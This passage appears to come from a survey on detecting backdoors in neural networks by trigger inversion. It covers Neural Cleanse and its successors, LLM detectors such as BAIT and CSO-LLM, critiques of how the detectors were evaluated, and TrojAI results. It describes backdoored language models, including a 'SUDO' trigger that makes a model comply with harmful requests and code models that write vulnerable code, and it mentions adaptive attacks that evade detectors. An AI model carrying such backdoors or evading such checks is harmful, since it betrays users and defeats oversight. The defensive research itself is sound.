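At a high temperature, the search runs smoothly but tends to return mixtures that match no real token. The model was not trained on such mixtures, so its response to them means little. At a low temperature, the search returns real tokens but easily gets stuck. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it step by step. The true trigger puts all the weight on one token in each position, and it should remain one of the best solutions at every temperature.

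If the search gets stuck, DBS raises the temperature again and continues from there. A real trigger should have an error close to zero, so DBS can check whether a better solution exists elsewhere, which is usually not possible in optimisation.

DBS takes the label with the lowest remaining error and flags the model if that error is below a threshold. This follows the reasoning of Neural Cleanse but uses error instead of trigger size. The threshold comes from models already known to be clean or infected, which a defender may not have. The defender also has to choose the trigger's length in advance.

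Reese and colleagues report testing DBS on 1,584 models from TrojAI rounds 6 to 8 and on 120 models with three stealthier attacks. DBS was more accurate than all four rival methods, with maximum gains of 12% to 43%. Unlearning with the triggers DBS found cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. The team that developed PICCOLO and DBS had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 in each of the five text-model rounds TrojAI held before it added large language models.

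### Searching for the attacker's text

For models that write text, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and the target together. They looked for a trigger that makes the model give the same answer to different prompts, and settled the answer one token at a time. In a test on one backdoored model, four search methods, including DBS, ended with an error of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

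The detector BAIT searches only for the target, the text the attacker wants the model to produce, and not for the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a chatbot answer "Click [malicious link] for more information". In training, the model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, so it learns both that the trigger leads to "Click" and that "Click" leads to the link. If the defender starts the answer with "Click", the model tends to complete the attacker's text even without a trigger in the prompt.

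Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token t, given the target tokens before it. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α<sup>2t/m</sup> / [ε·α<sup>(t−1)/m</sup> + (1 − ε)·(1 − β<sup>1/m</sup>)/(|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The model produces the full target with probability α when the trigger is present, and the expected answer to an ordinary prompt with probability β. Because the vocabulary is large, the last term is usually tiny. ε then nearly cancels out, and the bound is close to α<sup>(t+1)/m</sup>. With α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound is 0.78 for the last token, even if only 1% of the training examples contain the backdoor.

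The derivation assumes that the target's words appear together only in those examples. Few ordinary answers begin "We have kidnapped", so a model that has produced these words has learned essentially one continuation. The assumption holds less well after only the first word, because many ordinary answers begin with "We".

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer:

1. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.
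2. If one token clearly leads, BAIT accepts it. If the probabilities are spread widely, it abandons this starting token. In between, it tries the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident next step.
3. It continues to the end of the answer, up to 20 tokens, and averages the probabilities along the way. The model counts as backdoored if the best answer scores above 0.9.

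The second step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. For a model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the most likely word after "We" appeared to be "are", with a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.17 for "have". But "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely word after "are" was "looking", with a probability of only 0.17. BAIT therefore chose "have". With at least 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

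Across 122 open models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches adapted to the task. The five scored low mostly because it is hard to optimise trigger and target together, and none of them was designed for that. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT also came first in TrojAI round 19, with an AUC of 1.00. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and it worked on three closed OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Adaptive attackers could push BAIT's score below the threshold, but their backdoors either worked unreliably or made the model noticeably worse.

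Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect they call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model generates its target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

### Excluding words that fit the target label

A search for triggers in text also finds natural triggers, which are much more common in text than in pictures. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review may well make a clean model call it positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a detector should blacklist such words. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a complete blacklist is rarely available, and build the exclusion into the search instead.

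They use language models as classifiers that answer with one of a few fixed tokens. For a candidate trigger z and a target label t, their method minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

M(z) is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of t, averaged over clean texts from the other classes. It is low if the trigger works. C(z) is the average of

cos(φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x))

where φ gives the values in an intermediate layer, x is a text from another class and x′ is a text that really belongs to t. The cosine is close to 1 if the trigger moves x towards the genuine examples of t, and close to 0 if it moves x in an unrelated direction. Ex-Ray makes a similar comparison for images, but only after the search has finished.

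Li and colleagues show the penalty's effect on a film-review classifier whose backdoor trigger is "Tell me seriously". When they ranked single tokens by M alone, "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th. Adding the penalty moved "seriously" to second and "Effective" to 2,354th.

The full search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens to them, keeps the 20 best combinations and repeats until the improvement is small. A faster version optimises embeddings and detects backdoors without recovering the trigger.

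The experiments covered two tasks and four models (two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3, with up to four billion parameters). They used two triggers, the three-token "Tell me seriously" and the one-token "mb". Each setting had ten infected and ten clean models, of which the full search identified six to ten of the infected ones and wrongly flagged at most two clean ones. It recovered 73–100% of the tokens in the three-token trigger, and the one-token trigger in at least eight of every ten models.

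The table shows how many trigger tokens each method recovered from the larger Qwen3 model on a seven-topic task. It combines results from two ways of poisoning the training data. UAT is an earlier search method that picks tokens greedily by estimating how much each would help.

| Method | Three-token trigger | One-token trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 55 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
| Same search without the penalty | 13 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
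| UAT | 8 of 60 | 12 of 20 |
| PICCOLO | 3 of 60 | Not in its dictionary |
| DBS | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

PICCOLO doesn't try to recover whole triggers, so its low number is expected. More worryingly, it detected only one of 40 backdoors on the same models, though it raised no false alarms. DBS wrongly flagged nine of the ten clean models. PICCOLO did much better on a task with two labels. Li and colleagues had changed some of PICCOLO's settings and counted a detection only if it named the right target label, which may explain part of the gap from its earlier results.

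The full search is also slow, taking about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding version and eight minutes for DBS. The penalty also assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the target label. In one test, an adaptive attacker evaded both versions of CSO-LLM, though a simple input filter could then remove the trigger.

### Fixed phrases and open-ended behaviour

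Despite BAIT's perfect score, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They point to the number of possible inputs and to subtle triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

Both findings can hold, because the successful tests covered a narrow kind of backdoor. In the round 19 models that Shen and colleagues examined, the triggers and targets were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Another TrojAI team also reached an AUC of 1.00 in that round, by looking for text that the model had memorised. A fixed target text therefore seems to leave a strong trace that more than one method can find. Model size matters less, since BAIT correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters, in about 50 to 95 minutes each.

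Many harmful backdoors have no fixed target text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, give the example of a trigger word, "SUDO", that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The answer depends on the request, so its first word does not determine the rest. They call this a functional backdoor and describe it as substantially harder to detect. Backdoors that make a code model write vulnerable code are also functional. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will consistently generate the full target once it has the first token. A model may not do this when the vulnerable code has to fit each program. CSO-LLM avoids this problem by allowing only a few fixed answers, and Li and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

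Newer methods try to narrow the search by using what the model has retained from training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a search over the whole vocabulary as infeasible for many modern models. Its method first gets the model to reproduce memorised training data, which often includes complete poisoned examples, and then searches that text for triggers.

*From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the backdoored model to output its own trigger. The model generates candidates, and reinforcement learning rewards those that are short and cause the bad behaviour on a sample of prompts. Neural Cleanse uses the same two criteria but searches for triggers with gradients. A filter based on the recovered triggers detected inputs containing the real triggers with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five kinds of backdoor. However, the defender has to know in advance what kind of bad behaviour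 to look for.

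## Criticism of how the detectors were tested

Most of the results described so far come from each detector's developers, who also chose the models to test it on. Critics say that the detectors built on Neural Cleanse differ only slightly from it and share most of its assumptions, and that their developers tested them mainly on backdoors that satisfy those assumptions.

### Who makes the criticism

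Much of this argument appears in a 2020 survey by Gao, Doan and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. They call TABOR "an improvement over NeuralCleanse" that reconstructs the trigger more accurately, but write that both methods work only for small triggers and can't handle models with two labels. They object that Qiao and colleagues validated MESA only on 3 × 3 pixel triggers and assumed the defender knew the trigger's size and shape in advance. They also point out that the Scalable Trojan Scanner was tested only on small squares, and they expect it to fail on large triggers.

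The survey also rates defences against five variations of the basic attack. It rates Neural Cleanse, TABOR, DeepInspect and the Scalable Trojan Scanner as inapplicable to the same three: several triggers for one label, changes in the trigger's size, shape and position, and source-specific backdoors. This supports the claim that the later methods inherited the limits of Neural Cleanse. But the ratings come from a literature review, and at least one is hard to defend, because the TABOR experiments varied the trigger's size, shape and position.

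In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), Qiu, Ma and colleagues address the narrower question of whether a detector works throughout the conditions its developers set for it. They argue that researchers had "inadvertently ignored" this. To make the test fair to Neural Cleanse, they used a small fixed patch that covers about 3.5% of the picture and works on inputs from all classes. They still found failures when they changed the network or the number of labels, although they judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined. Their evidence on network depth is thin, with one clean and one backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network and dataset. Three researchers worked on both this paper and the 2020 survey, so the two are not fully independent.

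*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) makes a similar criticism of an earlier scanner that randomly selects what to search, a description that fits K-Arm. It describes the scanner as focused on "specific and simple types of backdoor attacks".

### Whether Neural Cleanse needs reference models

One criticism in the survey is wrong as stated. Gao, Doan and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse requires the defender to train reference models to set a threshold, which a customer who outsourced training for lack of computing power or expertise could not do.

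The test by Wang and colleagues needs no other models, because it compares the labels of one model with each other. In an infected traffic-sign model that the developers released as an example, the median trigger size is 64.5, the scaled spread is 13.2 and the smallest trigger has size 16.1. The anomaly index is therefore (64.5 − 16.1)/13.2 ≈ 3.7, which is above the threshold of 2 used for every model.

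A defender can run Neural Cleanse without reference models, but needs some to find out whether its threshold suits a new kind of model. When Harikumar and colleagues ran it on their traffic-sign models, the clean ones had anomaly indices from 0.73 to 23.30 and the infected ones from 11.64 to 71.08. For CIFAR-10, the ranges were 0.68 to 2.56 and 22.98 to 244.94. The standard threshold of 2 causes false alarms on both datasets. A threshold of 10 would have separated the clean and infected CIFAR-10 models perfectly, but no threshold could have separated the traffic-sign models, because their ranges overlap.

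### What the developers tested

The table covers the main detection tests of eight detectors. A question mark means that the answer is unknown.

| Detector | Datasets | Largest networks | Triggers | Clean / backdoored models | Adaptive attacker tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Digits, traffic signs, faces | VGG-Face | White squares, Trojan Attack patterns | Up to 6 / 6 | Harder variants only |
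| TABOR | Digits, traffic signs, ImageNet, faces | VGG16, ResNet50 | Squares, logos and other regular shapes | 2 / 40 in 2019, 5 / 100 in 2020 | No in 2019, ? in 2020 |
| MESA | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 3 × 3 pixel patches | 0 / 51 | No |
| DeepInspect | Digits, traffic signs, ImageNet, faces | VGG-Face, ResNet-18 | White squares, Trojan Attack patterns | Up to 5 / 5 | ? |
| Scalable Trojan Scanner | Traffic signs, CIFAR-10 | Four layers | Square patches up to 8 × 8 pixels | 100 / 100 | No |
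| K-Arm | TrojAI rounds 1–4, ImageNet, CIFAR-10, traffic signs | VGG16, DenseNet and others | Polygons, other small patches, input-specific patterns | 3,231 in total for TrojAI, 15 / 21 for the rest | One step only |
| FeatureRE | CIFAR-10, digits, traffic signs | ? | Patches, filters, warping, input-specific patterns | 20 / 20 per trigger type on CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| UNICORN | CIFAR-10 | ? | Patches, a filter, warping | 20 / 60 | ? |

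The criticism applies most to the first five detectors. Their developers tested them almost entirely on patches, and only Harikumar and colleagues used more than a handful of clean models. Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on far more models, but left colour filters out of their main comparison because some rival methods didn't support them. FeatureRE and UNICORN were tested on a wider range of triggers, but with few clean models.

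Some of the networks were also unrealistically simple. The CIFAR-10 models used to test the Scalable Trojan Scanner had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified about 67% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95% for the ResNet-18 that Qiao and colleagues started from. Studies disagree on whether depth makes detection harder. Guo and colleagues found that TABOR and Neural Cleanse both worked on deeper networks, including a ResNet50, and concluded that complexity doesn't affect detection. Qiu, Ma and colleagues concluded that it does for Neural Cleanse. Since each group tested only one or two backdoored models of each kind, the disagreement could easily come from details of training.

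### Few clean models

A detector that flags everything finds every backdoor, so its detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Estimating that rate takes many clean models. Suppose a detector clears all n clean models in a test. The highest false-alarm rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

TABOR raised no false alarms on the five clean models in its 2020 tests, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 45% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). With no false alarms on 20 clean models, the limit would be 14%, and with none on 100 it would be 3%.

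Running the detector repeatedly doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues repeated each DeepInspect experiment ten times, which averages out the randomness in the search but adds no new models. For MESA, the nine uninfected labels in each backdoored model partly substitute for clean models, and none produced a strong trigger. But training on a backdoor may also change how the model treats those labels.

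False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. A company might check 10,000 downloaded models, of which 100 have a backdoor. A detector that finds all 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise 595 alarms, and only 17% of them would be correct.

### Settings chosen on the test models

If developers adjust a detector until it works on certain models, its accuracy on those models overstates how well it works on others. The risk grows with the number of settings. The 2019 version of TABOR has six weights, and Guo and colleagues write that they identified the best values by hand. With one clean model per dataset, it would be easy to find a setting that happens to label that model clean.

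Shen and colleagues tried out settings for K-Arm on 40 models from TrojAI round 2, which was also part of the main test. These settings included five values for the trigger size below which a model counts as infected. The overlap probably had little effect, because 40 models are about 1% of the total. K-Arm's perfect result on models with input-specific triggers is more worrying, because Shen and colleagues raised one of the limits in its first step from 65% to 70% for that test. The target label stood out clearly in the two models they plot, so the change may not have been decisive, but a defender wouldn't know which limit to use.

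MESA's best repair result depends on a similar choice. Qiao and colleagues compared several success thresholds by measuring how well the attacker's real trigger still worked after repair, which a defender can't do. The choice of threshold had a modest effect, because the real trigger's success rate after repair stayed below 9.1% at every threshold they used.

There are two good ways to avoid this problem. One is to derive the threshold before seeing any models, as Harikumar and colleagues did for their entropy score. If a trigger works with probability at least 1 − δ, the entropy is highest when the remaining inputs spread evenly over the other C − 1 labels, so it is at most

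−(1 − δ)·log<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ) − δ·log<sub>2</sub>(δ/(C − 1)).

With δ = 0.01 and ten labels, this gives 0.113.

The other way is to test on hidden models. In the TrojAI competitions, teams submitted their detectors to a server that ran them on models without the teams knowing which had backdoors. K-Arm had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the first four rounds, including on models with filter triggers, so its good results don't come only from tuning. But the hidden models came from the same distribution as the public ones, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of model.

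### Triggers that fit the assumptions

The main assumption of Neural Cleanse is that triggers are small. Tests with small triggers can show that the search works when this assumption is true, but not how often attackers would use small triggers.

Some of the later tests are more circular than this. MESA searches for triggers of the same size as the planted one and pastes them at random positions, as the attack did. TABOR penalizes patterns that hide the main object, on the assumption that triggers are in corners. All the triggers were in corners in the 2019 tests of varied sizes and shapes, so those tests can't show how much the penalty impairs detection when an attacker puts a sticker on the object itself.

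### Weak baselines

A new method looks better if its developers run the older one badly or under conditions it wasn't designed for. DeepInspect, for example, was compared with Neural Cleanse on recovered images, which Neural Cleanse wasn't designed for. Harikumar and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with the standard threshold of 2, which produced about four false alarms on CIFAR-10 that a higher threshold would have avoided.

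Qiao and colleagues compared MESA with their own single-pattern search rather than with the original Neural Cleanse. They ran this search for five passes over the data but trained MESA's generators for 50. The search adjusts 27 numbers, which is easier than training a generator, so five passes may have been enough. Still, a longer search would have shown whether more passes reduced the variation between runs.

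### Attackers who know the detector

The tests so far concern attackers who follow a published recipe and ignore the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the backdoor to evade it, and published attacks of this kind have defeated Neural Cleanse. Qiu, Ma and colleagues distinguish these attacks from the failures they studied, in which a detector can fail on an unusual network or dataset without anyone intending it. An adaptive attack, once developed, works regardless of the dataset or task. An evaluation should cover both, because a detector that passes one test may fail the other.

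Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm against an adaptive attacker on ten CIFAR-10 models. As they made the attack stronger, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, while the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 80% to 65.5%. A buyer might reject a model with such low accuracy, so K-Arm still made the attack harder to carry out. An evaluation should therefore report detection, ordinary accuracy and attack success together for several strengths of attack, because detection accuracy alone could make K-Arm look perfect or ineffective, depending on the strength chosen.

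That test covered only K-Arm's first step, which discards unlikely labels. Shen and colleagues write that it is unclear how to attack the later steps and leave the question to future work. But an attacker may only need to defeat one step, so an evaluation has to consider each step as well as the whole detector. It should also give the attacker full knowledge of the thresholds and the chance to revise a failed attack. Even then, failing to find a successful attack is fairly weak evidence of security, especially if only the detector's own developers searched for one. Gao, Doan and colleagues ask developers to include adaptive attacks if possible, and acknowledge that defending against them is still an open challenge.

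### Replies to the criticism

Neural Cleanse's developers say they know of several cases in which incorrect configuration caused poor detection and repair, and they offer to help other researchers find the right settings. They also say that most of their settings worked for all the models they tested. Wrong settings could explain some of the conflicting results on traffic signs, where Neural Cleanse did much better in the NeuronInspect tests than in the TABOR tests.

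This reply is a better defense of the method than of its use in practice. Researchers who planted a backdoor can see that the search missed it and correct the settings. A defender with an unknown model sees only that the detector found nothing, and cannot tell whether the model is clean or the search was badly configured.

TABOR is also a partial counterexample to the claim that the detectors were tested narrowly. Guo and colleagues varied the size, shape and position of the trigger, and tested deeper networks, models with two backdoors and a second method of planting backdoors. They found failures of Neural Cleanse that its developers had not reported, even though all the triggers were fairly simple.

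There is also a good case for a limited threat model, a stated set of attacks that the detector should catch. Reese and colleagues explain that most backdoors in object detectors have patch triggers because an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object, while a change of visual style would require altering the whole scene. A backdoor detector that reliably finds patch triggers would therefore be useful even if it missed every other kind of trigger. This argument is weaker when the attacker can submit image files directly, because editing software can apply a filter as easily as a patch.

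The critics accept limited threat models too. Gao, Doan and colleagues recommend that developers state which attacks they consider and what the defender can do, and Shen and colleagues do this when they exclude large triggers and filters. A negative result then means only that the detector found no backdoor of the kind the developers included. But they still have to show that the detector finds those backdoors reliably on different networks and datasets, and that it rarely flags clean models.

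## What independent tests found

Independent researchers have tested Neural Cleanse on deeper networks, newer attacks, transformer models and compressed models. These academic studies are small, with 2 to 80 infected models each. The largest independent test of trigger inversion is the TrojAI programme. It produced 19,264 models, about half of them infected, and kept some hidden to compare the detectors that teams submitted.

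### Deeper networks

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues trained four large networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner for CIFAR-10 and a white triangle in the bottom left corner for traffic signs, and it covered 3.5% of the picture. Every backdoor worked more than 99% of the time, and the infected models were about as accurate as the clean ones.

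For each combination of network and dataset, Qiu, Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on one clean and one infected model.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Both models right | Both flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Neither flagged | Both flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Neither flagged | Neither flagged |
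| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Neither flagged | Neither flagged |

Neural Cleanse told the infected model from the clean one only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Overall, it caught three of the eight infected models and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean ones. The gap between the anomaly indices of the clean and infected models tended to shrink as the networks got deeper. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed trigger looked more like the target class and less like the planted shape. Qiu, Ma and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the search harder.

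The number of parameters can't explain the failures, because VGG19 has more parameters than ResNeXt152. Depth might explain them, but the networks also differ in design, and the experiment can't separate the two. The sample is also very small. With three detections out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 9% to 76%, even if we treat these models as a random sample of large networks.

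The same researchers still rated Neural Cleanse above the other two detectors they examined, ABS and MNTD, because it works in common cases. MNTD trains a classifier on thousands of example models to recognise infected ones.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues tested ABS on VGG16 and ResNet18 models with different shares of poisoned training images. ABS reconstructs possible triggers and flags a model if one works on more than 88% of images. With 11% of the training images poisoned, the planted triggers worked more than 99% of the time, but ABS missed the backdoors and gave the models scores close to those of clean models. The researchers think ABS works only if the backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons, which may happen only with much heavier poisoning, such as 50%. ABS also failed against an attack designed to evade it.

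MNTD was sensitive to how long the models had been trained. On one set of CIFAR-10 models, its AUC fell from 0.96 to about 0.50 when the clean test models had been trained for eight passes over the data instead of four. On 40 fully trained VGG11 models, half of them infected, its AUC was 0.43. The classifier apparently responded to how thoroughly a model had been trained at least as much as to backdoors.

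### Five detectors on one platform

*TrojanZoo*, by Pang and colleagues, compared more of the detectors related to Neural Cleanse. DeepInspect stayed below the detection threshold for every attack in that study. The table gives the mean anomaly index of the target label over ten infected models per attack.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | NeuronInspect | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.26 | 1.28 | 3.02 |
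| Trojan Attack | 2.69 | 2.49 | 0.59 | 4.16 |
| Reflection of another image | 2.48 | 2.32 | 0.78 | 4.10 |
| Trigger in random positions | 2.44 | 2.15 | 1.11 | 15.55 |
| Backdoor made to survive fine-tuning | 2.12 | 2.01 | 0.86 | 2.88 |
| Extra module added to the network | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.71 | Not applicable |
| Adversarial embedding (designed to evade defences) | 2.67 | 2.44 | 0.41 | 8.45 |
| Joint optimisation (designed to evade defences) | 1.66 | 1.89 | 0.52 | 3.15 |

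TABOR took 4,200 seconds per model, compared with 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, but it detected the same six attacks and had a higher index for only three of the eight. Its reconstructed triggers were no better overall. They overlapped more with the planted trigger for BadNets, less for the Trojan Attack and the reflection, and equally for the rest. Guo and colleagues had found TABOR far superior, but they tested triggers of many sizes, while the triggers here covered only 3 × 3 pixels. TABOR's extra constraints may therefore matter mainly for larger triggers.

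A mean index just above the threshold of 2 doesn't show that a detector is reliable. If ten models average 2.01, several of them probably fall below the threshold. The reported averages also cover only infected models, so they don't show how often each detector raises a false alarm.

ABS did best in this comparison, despite its failures in the tests by Qiu, Ma and colleagues. The results may differ partly because the two groups scored ABS differently. Pang and colleagues measured how much the target label stood out from the other labels, while Qiu, Ma and colleagues applied the fixed 88% limit. A reconstructed trigger that works 60% of the time would fail the fixed limit, but it would stand out if the triggers for the other labels worked only 10% of the time.

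*TrojanZoo* also reports a problem with repair by unlearning. After a model was repaired using the trigger that Neural Cleanse had found, Neural Cleanse classified it as clean, but ABS found a small trigger for each of its ten labels, all with success rates of about 94%. Before the repair, only the infected label had such a trigger. The same happened after unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, so inaccurate reconstruction wasn't the cause. Pang and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to create new weaknesses, though their detailed figures appear to come from a single model.

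### Transformer models

Neural Cleanse came out when nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over neighbouring pixels. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and use self-attention to relate each patch to all the others.

In *We must protect the Transformers* (2023), Raj, Roy and colleagues planted backdoors in two convolutional networks, two transformers and two hybrids of the two designs. The table shows the anomaly index that Neural Cleanse gave each infected model.

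| Model | Type | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | Convolutional | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ConViT | Hybrid | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Compact Transformer | Hybrid | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| ViT | Transformer | Wrong label | 1.71 |
| DeiT | Transformer | Wrong label | 1.31 |

The method failed on both transformers but worked on all the other models. In the transformers, several clean labels had very small triggers, some of them smaller than the one for the infected label. Repair also reduced accuracy more when it used the poorly reconstructed triggers. ViT classified 87% of traffic signs correctly after unlearning with the reconstructed trigger, compared with 96% after unlearning with the real one.

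Raj and colleagues suspect that dividing images into patches hides the trigger from a search that works on single pixels. Their evidence is preliminary. They compared the 100 neurons that respond most strongly to the real trigger with the 100 that respond most strongly to the reconstructed one. By the end of the search, the overlap was 59% for the six-layer network and 15% for ViT. But it was also only 14% for the Compact Transformer, where Neural Cleanse found the backdoor, so a low overlap doesn't explain the failures. The search also progressed more slowly on transformers, and a longer search might have done better.

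The study is a work in progress and used its own reimplementation of Neural Cleanse. It gives no anomaly indices for clean models, so the indices just above 2 are weak evidence of successful detection. TrojAI results suggest that transformers are not a general obstacle to detection. One of TrojAI's later image rounds included vision transformers, and a team in that round reached an AUC of 0.86, though it used a different method and had labelled example models.

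### Compressed models

Companies often compress a model before using it. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 32, which leaves only 256 or 16 possible values. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether detectors still work on the compressed model. They planted a backdoor triggered by a 3 × 3 white square in two ResNet-18 models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, then ran five defences on each at three levels of precision.

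Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors at 32 bits, neither at 8 bits, and only the one in the traffic-sign model at 4 bits. The other four defences detected nothing at any precision, so total detections fell to zero at 8 bits only because Neural Cleanse missed the two backdoors it had detected at 32 bits. The backdoors had success rates of at least 91% at every precision.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The last column applies the formula for the anomaly index to the infected label.

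| Precision | Accuracy | Attack success | Trigger size, infected label | Median size | MAD | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | 215.6 | 282.1 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 | Undefined |
| 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | 222.9 | 246.1 | 33.9 | 0.5 |

At 4 bits, the CIFAR-10 model lost so much accuracy that few people would use it. The traffic-sign model's accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.6%, and Neural Cleanse still worked on it. Pandey and Ye reasonably suggest that the damage to the CIFAR-10 model also disturbed the signs of the backdoor.

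The 8-bit result is more important in practice because this compression did not reduce accuracy, but it probably has more to do with the search than with the backdoor. The search produced a trigger of exactly the same size for every label. Pandey and Ye explain that rounded weights create flat regions where the optimiser gets little guidance. If it gets none at all from the classification error, only the penalty on size still affects the masks, and this penalty is the same for every label. All the masks would then shrink at the same rate and end up the same size. In the 4-bit test, the program rounded the weights but did the calculations with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the search gave different sizes for different labels. A defender with an 8-bit model could probably do the calculations in 32-bit numbers too.

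Even at 32 bits, the search seems to have worked poorly. The planted trigger had nine pixels, or 27 values counting each colour channel separately, but the reconstructed one had a size of 215.6. Wang and colleagues had recovered triggers slightly smaller than the planted ones in similar models. The difference may arise because Pandey and Ye fixed the weight of the size penalty at 0.01, while the original program adjusts it during the search. Their main advice, to scan a model before compressing it, is still sensible, but it doesn't help a buyer who receives only the compressed version.

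### How TrojAI tested detectors

The TrojAI competitions avoided several weaknesses of these small studies. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests. For each round it built a new collection of models and usually divided them into three sets. It published the training set and identified which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set secret, ran the submitted detectors on it and posted the scores. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually use the scores to fit their detectors to the test set. To check for this, NIST kept a hidden third set, called the holdout set.

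Each detector ran on NIST's computers without internet access. It had to automatically estimate the probability that each model had a backdoor, and its developers couldn't step in to fix a failed search. Some rounds also had time limits, such as ten minutes per object-detection model in round 10.

In the early image rounds, the models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or photographic filters. Reese and colleagues describe models with up to four triggers, and triggers that worked only on one class, in one place or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, NIST also trained it on correctly labelled images where the trigger should have no effect. NIST trained the models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, because a detector can easily mistake ordinary errors for a backdoor. This reduced false alarms, but they remained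 a major issue throughout the programme.

NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability p of being infected, its penalty is

−ln p if the model is infected, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean,

averaged over all models. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and lower is better. For a clean model, an answer of 0.9 costs 2.3, 0.999 costs 6.9, and 1 costs infinitely much. The teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities. NIST later switched to AUC.

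AUC isn't affected by badly scaled probabilities, but it also doesn't measure how well a threshold is chosen. Qiu, Ma and colleagues object to the tests of MNTD for this reason, because a user with one model needs a verdict and can't compute an AUC. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.90, and its scores for clean and infected models follow two normal distributions of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would then catch only about 57% of infected ones.

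### Results on image classifiers

In their chapter on trigger inversion, Reese and colleagues list the best results of three teams. The Purdue team developed K-Arm and Ex-Ray, the SRI team developed the topological method of Hu and colleagues, and the third team came from Indiana University. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the cross-entropy, and a dash means the list has no entry.

| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
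|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 100 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| 2 (August 2020) | 144 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 288 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 288 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| 11 (September 2022) | 216 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

Purdue's results hardly changed over the first four rounds, even though NIST tried to make each round harder. The differences between Purdue and SRI are mostly too small to matter. With 288 test models, half of them infected, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02, so SRI's lead in round 4 could be chance.

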